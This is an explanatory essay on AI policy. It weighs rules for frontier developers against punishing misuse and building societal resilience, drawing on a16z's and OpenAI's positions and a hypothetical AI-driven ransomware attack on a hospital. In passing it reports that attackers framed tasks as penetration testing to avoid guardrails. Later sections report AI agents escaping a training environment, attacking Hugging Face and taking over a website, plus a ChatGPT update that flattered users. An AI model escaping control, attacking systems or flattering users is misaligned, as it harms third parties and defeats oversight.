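# Societal resilience and misuse enforcement as the AI industry's alternative to frontier AI regulation

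## Where the law can act on a dangerous AI capability

Since 2023 legislators, especially in the United States, have argued over how to keep powerful AI systems from helping people do serious harm. One approach requires the companies that build the systems to test a model before release, guard it against theft, admit auditors and report accidents. Some AI developers, investors and governments would rather have the law punish people who use AI to do harm, and have society protect its hospitals, banks and power grids better against attack, with few or no binding duties on developers. Critics answer that these measures will not be enough, and some add that companies favor them mainly because they cost the companies little.

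An example helps show where the two approaches differ. Suppose a criminal gang uses AI to break into a hospital's network, encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom. This case is hypothetical but plausible. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had used ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing (attacking a network with its owner's permission, to find the weak points), for real break-ins. ARTEX passes the work to AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps on their own. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and health care was among the sectors under attack, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026). The FBI did not name any hospital that had been breached, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

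*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI along a chain of five links: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. For lawmakers, it helps to split diffusion into release (what the developer puts out) and access (who gets to use it), and to add recovery at the end. **Upstream rules** are duties or limits on those who build and release a model, and cover training, release and access. **Downstream enforcement** applies criminal and civil law to people or firms that use AI to cause harm, during or after the act. **Societal resilience** is society's capacity to prevent, withstand and recover from harm once a capability has spread.

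### Training and release

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, but a statute needs a definition that officials can measure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, uses the amount of computation. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including later fine-tuning. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, developers of the largest models must produce safety frameworks, report incidents, set up internal governance and protect whistleblowers. Developers pay for these measures themselves, although a California State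 Assembly committee analysis describes a less stringent transparency report for those that make under $500 million.

Governments can also restrict AI training by controlling access to hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Chipmakers and data-centre owners lose business as a result.

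Any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Citing both figures, Bernardi and colleagues argue that a rule tied to an absolute level of capability would end up covering small firms and perhaps private citizens, which they think neither practical nor desirable. A rule tied to computation could instead cover too little, since a dangerous capability may one day require fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislature acknowledged in the act's findings (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

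Next the developer chooses how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers and sells access, it can continue to filter requests and close accounts. If it publishes an **open-weight model**, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, it cannot withdraw access. Rules at this stage could require tests before release, release in stages and outside audits. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Testing and delay burden developers, but restrictions on release also affect honest users. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations, but until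 then honest customers could not use those models.

Whether a restriction is worth its drawbacks depends on **marginal risk**, the risk an AI model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. A model that repeats a published guide to ransomware adds little risk compared with one that finds the hole in a hospital's firewall by itself. SB 53 contains a version of this test. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

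The same definition probably leaves out our hospital. According to Goodwin, a risk is catastrophic under the law only if one incident could kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The average health-care data breach cost $6.64 million in 2026, according to an IBM study reported in *Healthcare data breaches cost $6.64M on average* (Diaz, 2026). That is about 1/150 of the damage threshold, though the two figures measure different kinds of loss. Safeguards that a developer builds against catastrophes may still stop an ordinary ransom gang, but only as a side benefit. Much of the dispute over upstream rules concerns rare and very large harms, and most attacks on hospitals are neither rare nor very large.

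### Access and use

The gang now needs a model to work with. At this stage, the developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, refuse suspicious requests and ban accounts, and a law could require it to do so. The developer pays for the monitoring, and customers have some legitimate requests refused by mistake.

A ban by one American developer may only send attackers to another supplier. ARTEX, for example, has no model of its own and plugs into those of outside providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On the attackers' installations that the FBI analysed, Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI attributed this to the models' capabilities, their low cost and a lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the task as penetration testing. Amazon's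 security researchers also found a campaign that stole customers' keys to commercial models and used them to pay for further theft. But if attackers prefer models without guardrails, as the FBI's explanation suggests, guardrails must hinder them to some extent.

The criminal law applies at the next stage, the break-in itself. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not AI helps, so a prosecutor needs no new AI statute to bring charges. The Cyber Strategy that the FBI published in September 2026 commits the bureau to investigate intrusions, attribute them, impose consequences on those responsible and support victims. Taxpayers fund that work. Punishment comes after the harm, but it is meant mainly to deter attackers beforehand. Bernardi and colleagues therefore class it among measures that avoid harmful use, alongside those that make an attack harder to carry out.

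The threat of prosecution has to reach the attacker, however. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in health care in 2025. John Riggi, an adviser to the American Hospital Association, attributes the vast majority of the ransomware attacks to foreign gangs, mainly Russian-speaking ones. According to El Español's *Los ciberataques crecen un 24% en lo que va de año* (2026), the summer of 2026 also showed that an attack no longer needs anyone to direct it. But when the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of British schools in September 2026, the security firm Bitdefender concluded that a person had set the goals and an AI model had handled the mechanical work, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*. In a case like that, there is still someone to prosecute if the police can find and arrest them.

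### Harm and recovery

If nothing has stopped the gang by now, the damage depends on how the hospital built its network. Ras Al Khaimah Hospital in the United Arab Emirates uses firewalls, extra identity checks for remote access, and segmentation, which divides the network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. It also keeps backups and rehearses for system failures, its head of IT told The National (*How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?*, 2026). Such defences can work. In autumn 2026 attackers gained access to the French Blood Establishment's cold stores through one of its vendors and raised the temperature limits to dangerous levels, but staff noticed in time to save the blood, according to KJZZ's *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026). Nobody has reported that AI played a part in that attack.

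AI can help defenders as well. Andrew Bailey, the FBI's co-deputy director, told the hospitals' association in April 2026 that the authorities can use on defence what "the bad guys can use" on offence (AHA, 2026). But hospitals have to buy the tools and hire people to run them. Even well-funded hospitals can end up queuing for the same few specialist firms during a wave of attacks, a shortage that Legal 500 warns its readers to plan for.

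Recovery means restoring the records, treating patients in the meantime and settling who pays. More than 65 cyberattacks disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026, according to a US Health Management Academy count cited by The National. Hospitals diverted ambulances and postponed operations, which harmed patients. Insurers cover part of the financial loss, but AI has complicated the terms of their policies. Carolina Daantje, who runs cyber risk at the insurance broker Willis, said in November 2026 that 40% of the conditions in its policies had required a person to be behind an attack, and that the firm had since had to cover attacks by AI alone (reported by El Español). Patients can also sue, but their lawsuits may target the hospital because a gang abroad is harder to sue. An attack on Kettering Health, an Ohio hospital group, in May 2025 led to 44 lawsuits over patient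 care, according to Paubox, a company that sells email security to hospitals.

By resilience, people mostly mean hardening and recovery, although they use the word in different ways. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it was, and adaptation, which may change it. A hospital copes when it restores its network to the way it was last week. It could also adapt by redesigning its wards to run for a month without the network, but that would cost much more.

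When the law acts early in the chain, the cost falls mostly on developers and their customers, but later it shifts to taxpayers, hospitals, insurers and patients. Choosing where the law acts therefore also means choosing who pays, unless a government transfers the cost, for instance by taxing developers to pay for hospital defences.

### Which government decides

In the United States the choice also depends on **preemption**, in which a federal law or order displaces state law on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave alone the states' rules for those who deploy or use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If Congress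 replaced the state duties with strong federal ones, rules on developers would survive at the federal level. If it replaced them with weak duties or none, the law would rely mostly on enforcement against users, whether or not anyone had argued for that on its merits. Under "floor preemption", which one of the bill's sponsors now favours, states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. At the end of November 2026 Congress had not yet passed a preemption statute.

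Most of this timeline's federal dates for July 2025 onwards come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

- **16 May 2023:** Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testifies on AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee.
- **30 October 2023:** President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the Californian forerunner of SB 53.
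- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- **29 September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
- **11 December 2025:** President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws.
- **20 March 2026:** The White House publishes a legislative framework for AI.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department makes Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.
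- **23 July 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **19 November 2026:** Trahan releases an outline of the bill with floor preemption.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who speak up for enforcement or resilience may be making any of three claims, and the difference lies in a couple of small words:

- punish misuse *instead of* regulating models;
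- build resilience *instead of* regulating models;
- build resilience *as well as* regulating models.

Resilience and punishment are alternatives to regulation only if they replace it. A legislator who accepts either as a replacement has a reason to vote against a bill like SB 53, but one who wants resilience as well as regulation can vote for both the bill and hospital backups. A measure is a substitute for regulation if it can reach the safety target alone, and a complement if it is needed alongside regulation. Hardly anyone disputes that punishment should accompany regulation, since no supporter of model testing opposes prosecuting ransomware gangs.

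The claim that society needs resilience is easy to confuse with the claim that resilience can replace regulation of developers, because both draw on the same evidence. Proof that backups save lives is a good argument for backups, but it does not show that a developer can skip its tests. Bernardi and colleagues make several arguments that an opponent of regulation could also make: limits on models grow less feasible as more people can train them, safeguards fail, and restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Yet they call adaptation a "crucial complement" to limits on models. They also ask companies to release frontier systems in stages so that society has time to prepare, which makes resilience depend partly on developers' restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats resilience as an added layer of defence beside technical safeguards and developers' risk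 management, and describes present efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

Two questions remain about the claims that do offer an alternative. The first is whether punishing misuse and hardening society, without binding rules for developers, would keep the harm within bounds that the public would accept. The second is whether companies sincerely believe in this approach or promote it mainly because it spares them those rules. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, since a company may argue for resilience out of self-interest and still be right about hospitals. Whether the alternative is adequate depends partly on how well defences hold and whether prosecution deters anyone. Evidence of sincerity has to come from how the companies responded to actual bills and where they spent their money.

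## The investors' case: regulate the use of AI, not its development

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an American venture capital firm, argues that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies build it. Its founders set the theme in July 2024 with *The Little Tech Agenda*, which called bad government policy the number one threat to startups, or "Little Tech" (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). The firm's fullest programme is *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. It came out on the Wednesday of the week after President Trump signed his order on state AI laws, according to The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz*. Trump signed on 11 December 2025, so the roadmap dates from 17 December.

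a16z has money at stake. Its funds hold investments in numerous AI developers, according to its *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025). The firm and its founders had also given over $115 million in the current election cycle, according to a New York Times figure cited in Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026).

a16z does not reject every law on models. In February 2025, in a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, it assigned laws on their design, construction and performance to the federal government. But it wants lawmakers to hold off until someone has shown what new risk the models bring, so for now it offers enforcement as a substitute for most upstream rules.

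### Hammers, computers and internet protocols

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025), a16z's head of AI policy, argued that the law should treat AI as it treats hammers. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, not the manufacturer. He added that no single law dictates how to build a computer, and that Congress never burdened the protocols that carry web pages and email. Developers could build on those protocols freely, and anyone who used what they built to break the law was liable.

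His colleague Jai Ramaswamy, a former prosecutor, gave a closer parallel in a January podcast, a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026). Writing malware is not in itself a crime in the United States, he said, but sending it out to compromise other people's computers is. Defenders write much the same code to test their own systems, so often only the way software is used makes it criminal. ARTEX, the penetration-testing program that criminals used against real targets, is a good example because a hospital's own testers could use it too.

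Yet US law governs the making of drugs, aircraft and explosives, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in mid-2026 for binding AI rules like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Perault raised the same comparison with Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, on the firm's podcast. Casado replied that a computer already has to meet extra rules if it is installed in an airplane, but computers in general do not.

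a16z could also argue that those products have narrower uses. An aviation regulator knows what an airliner is for and what counts as a failure, so it can write a test. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, and a rule aimed at the worst uses may burden the others.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to regulate everything a model might do, but it is weaker against a rule aimed at one dangerous capability. Explosives have legitimate uses in mines and quarries, yet their manufacturers need a federal licence because one misuse can kill many people before the police arrive. Unlike a hammer, a model can also supply expertise that its user lacks. In the roadmap, a16z itself warns that AI lets people with minimal technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.

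History only partly supports a16z's case, because lawmakers' tendency to wait doesn't show that waiting was wise. The Los Angeles Times column describes how American regulation has usually followed the damage. A court in effect outlawed hydraulic gold mining in 1884, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission five years after the crash of 1929. Ramaswamy thinks lawmakers have little choice but to wait, since nobody around 2000 could have foreseen what social media would become. But the columnist points out that by 1884 the miners had already devastated the Sacramento Valley.

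### Aiming at the wrongdoer

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* calls rules on development a "bank shot", the billiards term for an indirect shot off the cushion. It argues that a government can prevent fraud directly, by banning it and prosecuting fraudsters, or indirectly, by asking everyone who builds a tool to assess whether a fraudster might one day use it. Perault had used the same metaphor in February 2025 in Marketplace's radio segment *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, where he also called model rules "a tax on math".

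For ordinary fraud this is persuasive. The offence exists, someone committed it, and almost everyone else who used the same model did nothing wrong. But the direct shot has to be able to reach its target, and a foreign ransomware gang may be out of range. (Whether prosecution deters such people is a question for evidence, not analogy.)

The argument also assumes a wrongdoer. Casado allowed in January 2026 that regulating development might be worth discussing if someone showed that a system could not be contained, but he insisted that nobody had. By September, concern was mounting in Washington about AI agents that escape human control and hack into private companies, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). An escape does not prove that containment is impossible, but a prosecutor may find no user who intended the break-in.

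a16z's next argument is that the necessary laws already exist. "There are no exceptions in the law for AI," wrote Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. A lender that discriminates with a model has still discriminated, and a swindler who writes his letters with one has still committed fraud. This is correct as far as it goes, and a16z accepts that the law may have gaps. It wants the Justice Department to look for them and Congress to fill them.

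Some of Andreessen Horowitz's own investments may exploit those gaps. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of them for the Midas Project, a critic of the industry, and accused many of the companies of breaking rules or designing products to exploit holes in consumer protection. One runs a bot farm whose fake accounts pass off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people. These complaints are mostly about applications, so a better law on use could deal with them, and they are weak evidence that frontier models need rules of their own.

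It is harder to reconcile a16z's confidence in existing law with its wish to change that law in developers' favour. Its liability guide proposes a presumption that the user, not the developer, is liable for what a model produces on request. A plaintiff could overcome that presumption where the developer was clearly responsible, for instance by designing the product to do wrong. The firm also suggests that lawmakers consider caps on damages and a cut-off date for claims. Defendants would pay only for their own share of the fault, and public authorities, not private litigants, would bring cases about AI development.

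Law and economics scholars would object that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. That is often the developer, since a user cannot alter a model. a16z grants that this has "intuitive appeal" but fears that developers would protect themselves with blunt measures, such as refusing whole categories of questions, making the product worse for everybody. This is a real drawback, but courts can already weigh it, because in many design-defect cases the plaintiff must show that a safer design was feasible and worth its drawbacks. a16z endorses that test in the same guide. If courts apply it well, it is unclear why developers need the presumption too.

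a16z models its proposed caps and cut-off dates on the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries and a 1994 statute that protects makers of small aircraft from old claims. Both cover products whose design a federal agency approves before sale, but a16z would adopt the limits on liability without requiring that approval.

### Small firms and large ones

In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, another a16z partner, described a typical AI startup as seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. An impact assessment that Google would pass to its lawyers can badly slow such a company. Uncertainty alone can also hurt a startup. According to Casado, one investor withdrew an offer to a startup because nobody knew what the rules would be, and the startup will probably not survive. a16z concludes that rules aimed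 at the largest companies would protect them from competition.

Others share this worry. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of the few laboratories with the most computing power and capital. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, feared that smaller rivals would have to sell or close. But both were talking about a freeze on development, a far heavier measure than an audit. Joe Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and might profit from rules that entrenched it, but he also warned against an "oligopoly" that controls AI policy, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic investor criticises top tech firms for weaponising AI fear*.

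a16z is not a pure champion of the small. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds the "Little Tech" label hollow because Marc Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta.

The cost argument also has a practical weakness, because a law can impose lighter duties on small firms, as SB 53 does for those below $500 million in revenue. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a16z itself prefers revenue to other thresholds because a company with large sales can probably afford lawyers. But it objects that one company with few employees reached annualized revenue of $500 million after about 15 months, and would then face the same duties as Google. That company could still use some of its revenue to hire the staff it needed to comply.

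So the argument is strong against duties that reach every developer and against fifty different sets of state rules, but weak against duties on a handful of rich companies. A revenue test could also miss dangerous models, a problem a16z doesn't discuss. Appenzeller says a couple of doctoral students can sometimes raise over $100 million to train a model. They could train a dangerous one before they had sold anything.

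Appenzeller also argues that if American rules hold back American models, criminals will download foreign ones. The FBI found Chinese models on ARTEX installations, which is consistent with his argument. Casado estimates that when a startup pitching to him uses an open model, it is a Chinese one about 80% of the time. He blames this partly on American legal uncertainty, though he admits that regulation is not the only cause. He also says that nobody comes close to the best closed American models. While that remains true, American rules would still cover the most capable systems.

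### What the law would have to define

Casado opposes defining AI in a statute. He argues that no agreed definition exists and that the old ones now look silly, so a law that describes the system will have loopholes. In his view, lawmakers can specify only the system's uses.

SB 53 tries to avoid the problem by counting training operations, but Appenzeller calls any such threshold "a time bomb". Nvidia's H100 chip performs about four quadrillion operations a second, he says, a thousand times more than a comparable chip ten years earlier. His example of a threshold is 10^23 operations. One H100 running nonstop at that speed would reach it in under ten months, so he is right that this threshold is too low to single out giants. The same chip would need about 800 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26. If chips improve a thousandfold again over the next decade, that time would also fall to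 under ten months, but the legislature would have those ten years to change the number.

His second objection is harder to answer. Many startups take an open model and train it further, and he asks whose operations should count. SB 53 counts both the original developer's and the startup's, but the startup can't work out the total if the developer never published its figure. Requiring developers to publish the figure would solve much of this, but a16z doesn't include it among the disclosures it proposes.

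Those disclosures need definitions too. In its roadmap, a16z would require them from developers of "base models" but exempt "less powerful" models, so somebody would have to decide how to measure a model's power.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that AI will affect hospitals differently from banks or schools, so Congress should set a baseline for uses of AI and let each sector's agency adapt it. This approach makes sense for a model that misreads an X-ray, but it works less well for a model that helps people attack hospitals, banks and schools.

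### What the roadmap asks for

The roadmap has nine "pillars". Only the first is mainly about punishing misuse.

| Pillar | Where it belongs | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmful uses | Downstream enforcement | Money, staff and expertise for enforcement agencies; a search for gaps in the law |
| 2. Children | Upstream rules on access, some enforcement | Parental consent under 13; parental controls; protocols for self-harm |
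| 3. Cyber and national security | Resilience | Government testing; information sharing; defensive AI |
| 4. Transparency | Upstream rules | Basic "model facts" |
| 5. Federal and state roles | Division of powers | Congress leads on development; states police harmful use |
| 6. Talent | Industrial policy | Training and apprenticeships |
| 7. Infrastructure | Industrial policy | Shared computing and data; more energy |
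| 8. Research | Industrial policy, some resilience | Grants, including for AI cyber defence |
| 9. Government services | Public administration | AI plans and pilot projects in agencies |

The roadmap's heaviest duties on companies are those that protect children. For catastrophic risks, it assigns work to the government and puts almost no duties on developers.

The roadmap would require developers of base models to publish who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports and its terms of use. Perault had suggested the idea in *AI Model Facts*, which a16z released in April 2025, according to Axios' *Little Tech counters AI transparency mandates* (2025). His earlier list also included scores on standard benchmarks where these were uncontroversial and cheap to produce. The roadmap's list omits these scores, and a hospital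 could not learn from it whether a model can break through a firewall.

a16z has a constitutional reason for asking so little. American courts let the government compel commercial disclosures mainly when they are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Perault cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against Californian disclosure duties for online companies, and he expects that a duty to predict a model's future risks would fail in the same way. He may be right about predictions. The result of a test that the developer has already run looks much more like a fact, and a duty to guard a model against theft requires no speech at all.

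a16z suggests that a federal technical office test whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and whether they can evade human control. This is a significant concession from a firm that talks of a tax on math. But the roadmap does not require developers to submit models before release or specify what should happen if one fails. The office could test any model already on the market, but if an open-weight model failed at that stage, it would be too late to withdraw it.

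In December 2024, a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* urged governments to concentrate on marginal risk. Casado now cites Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for the view that the size of that risk is an open research question. If it is, someone has to measure it, and testing before release would give the earliest answer.

### Whether attackers and defenders gain equally

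In the roadmap's passage on cyberattacks, a16z is much more certain. It claims that AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it makes both attackers and defenders more capable. Just before that, a16z warns that AI could let many more governments and criminals mount attacks that only the most sophisticated can manage today. Both statements can be true only if defence improves enough to cancel out the extra attacks.

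The expected damage from attacks is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from a success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gangs make 1,000 attempts on hospitals in a year and 3% succeed, which gives 30 breaches. If AI triples the attempts, the hospitals must cut the success rate to 1% just to stay at 30. If they don't improve at all, there are 90 breaches. If they cut the rate only to 2%, there are 60, twice as many as before, even though both sides have become more capable. To keep the expected damage from rising, the defenders' gains must therefore match the attackers' in size and also offset any increase in the damage per breach.

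They also have to arrive in time. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while the defender has to wait for a fix and then install it on every machine. In October 2026 a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before the fix was due. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #191*, thought it likely that many small websites would never recover. He did not attribute the flaw to AI, so the episode illustrates only the problem of timing. Hurried fixes can also cause failures. Reviewing a week of incidents that November, Zvi noted with some sarcasm in *AI #195* that organisations blamed several on rapid patching rather than on attackers.

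Keeping pace with attackers also depends on money. A large bank may well manage it while a rural clinic falls behind, and a national average would hide the difference. Outside computing, it is even less certain that defenders can keep up. AI might help design a vaccine as quickly as it helps design a pathogen, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to millions.

The claim is useful as a warning that limits on models can also hinder defenders. A hospital that can't use a capable model to find its own weak points is worse off if the gang attacking it has one. a16z wants antitrust exceptions so that AI companies can share information about misuse. It also wants to relax the model-validation rules that it blames for slowing banks' use of defensive AI, and it wants the government to buy the best defensive systems. These are sensible ways to help defenders keep up, but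 they would hardly be necessary if AI already helped attackers and defenders equally.

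## The developers' case: society becomes safer by using AI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argues for resilience on different grounds from a16z. It holds that society learns to live safely with AI largely by using it, so developers should release models early and keep improving them. OpenAI calls this approach **iterative deployment**, and expects public use of successive models to reveal problems and help norms adapt. The argument is compatible with strict laws for developers. Since 2023 OpenAI has combined it first with a proposal for licences, then with a request for voluntary cooperation, and since June 2026 with support for mandatory testing.

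### Learning from release

OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that it could not predict every way people would use or abuse its models, so it had to learn from real use. Its staff can test a model for dangers they think of, but millions of users will try things that nobody at the company imagined.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared misuse. In March 2025 it explained that this caution came from an older view of AI, in which a system as able as a person would arrive in one leap. It now expected a long series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, and thought that experience with one was the best preparation for the next. If the steps are small, the surprises should be small too, and the developer can correct each one before moving on.

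This worked roughly as intended in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise even their bad ideas. OpenAI's own tests had not stopped the update, but users complained and the company withdrew it within days.

Developers also expect people and institutions to adapt. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Photoshop had fooled people until they learned that anyone can doctor a picture. He expected the same to happen with AI, but with much greater force. In an early version of this argument a few months before, OpenAI had written that a gradual transition would give institutions time to adjust and to put regulation in place.

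OpenAI also thinks that broad access to AI can itself make society safer. A hospital's security team can use a good model to look for weak points, and a teacher who uses one every day will know what it gets wrong. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a "Right to AI", under which governments would treat access as essential infrastructure and make it affordable.

### Problems that release reveals too late

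Flattery is an easy case for iterative deployment because many users saw it and OpenAI could undo it. Developers would find it much harder to discover this way that a model can help someone design a pathogen. Few people would ask for such help, those who did would hide it, and the first public sign might be an outbreak. Specialists who test the model before release have a better chance of finding out in time.

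Correction also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering update, but it can't withdraw the open-weight models it published in August 2025.

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened before the models involved were released. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted days, and nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. A more gradual public release would not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI was still working on the models.

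Society can adapt only to problems it hears about. That spring, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials knew of this for weeks without making it public, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Iterative deployment therefore works better with an upstream rule that legally requires developers to report such incidents.

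Broad access is also in tension with OpenAI's plans for cyber defence. Greg Brockman, the company's president, has described a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best models can help defenders repair critical systems before powerful tools for attack become widespread. The window exists only while attackers lack equally good models, so releasing the most capable model to everyone at once would eliminate it. In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) accordingly asks for "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence. The company's case for broad access is therefore strongest for ordinary models, since it prefers to give selected defenders the most dangerous capabilities first.

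### Fire, electricity and cars

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, supports the argument with history. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba recalls that fire burned down cities until people developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity was also dangerous at first. In the years after Thomas Edison's power station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, faulty wiring started fires and killed workers and bystanders, and some cities debated giving electricity up. Engineers made it safer with insulation and circuit breakers, and the industry created testing bodies and the National Electrical Code. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has made a similar comparison with cars.

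These examples support resilience, but they don't show that a society can make a dangerous technology safe through adaptation alone, without rules for its makers. Builders have to follow building codes before anyone moves in. The National Electrical Code began as a private standard, but electricians have to follow it where American states and cities have written it into law. Zaremba counts both codes as part of resilience, so he uses the word to cover public adaptation as well as binding duties.

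The law licenses drivers and punishes drunk ones, but since the 1960s it has also set safety standards for car manufacturers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* criticizes the old approach to car safety, but grants that safety bumpers, seat belts and back-up cameras have made accidents rarer and less severe. American carmakers certify their own cars and can sell them without prior government approval, though the government can order a recall. Cars are thus a precedent for binding standards without licensing manufacturers, though a recall would come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

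The history does support OpenAI on one point. Nobody could have written a good electrical code in 1882, because engineers still had to learn from fires which wires and fittings were dangerous. A law written too early might have regulated the wrong things. But people died while the engineers learned, and learning from accidents is tolerable only if each one is small enough for society to survive and study. Developers and legislators worry about frontier models partly because a single accident might be larger than that.

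A further difficulty is speed, which Zaremba calls the "critical difference" between AI and earlier technologies. He says society took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but has only years to do so for AI. Suppose a hospital group needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment, and developers release a more capable model every six months. By the time the group has finished, three newer models are out, and the new equipment may have weaknesses that only those models can find. The group could work faster if it had more money. Otherwise someone has to slow the releases, and OpenAI cannot promise that for its competitors.

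### What OpenAI has asked of Washington

In his May 2023 testimony, Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license models above a certain capability level and could revoke those licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. At the same hearing, he offered adaptation as a complement to these strict upstream rules, defending iterative deployment and warning against building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once.

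By March 2025 OpenAI's position had changed. In its submission to the White House, which was preparing a national AI plan, it proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government as a substitute for binding duties. Developers who took part would get relief from state rules on frontier models. OpenAI's main reasons were the freedom to innovate and competition with China, and societal resilience played little part. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

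Resilience became prominent in 2026. In April OpenAI published an industrial policy paper suggesting that the government prepare playbooks for containing dangerous AI systems after release and create a way for companies to report safety incidents. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026). They complemented other safety measures, but OpenAI had not yet said how much the law should require of developers. In May Lehane still thought that AI companies needed "light regs", according to a paraphrase in Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026).

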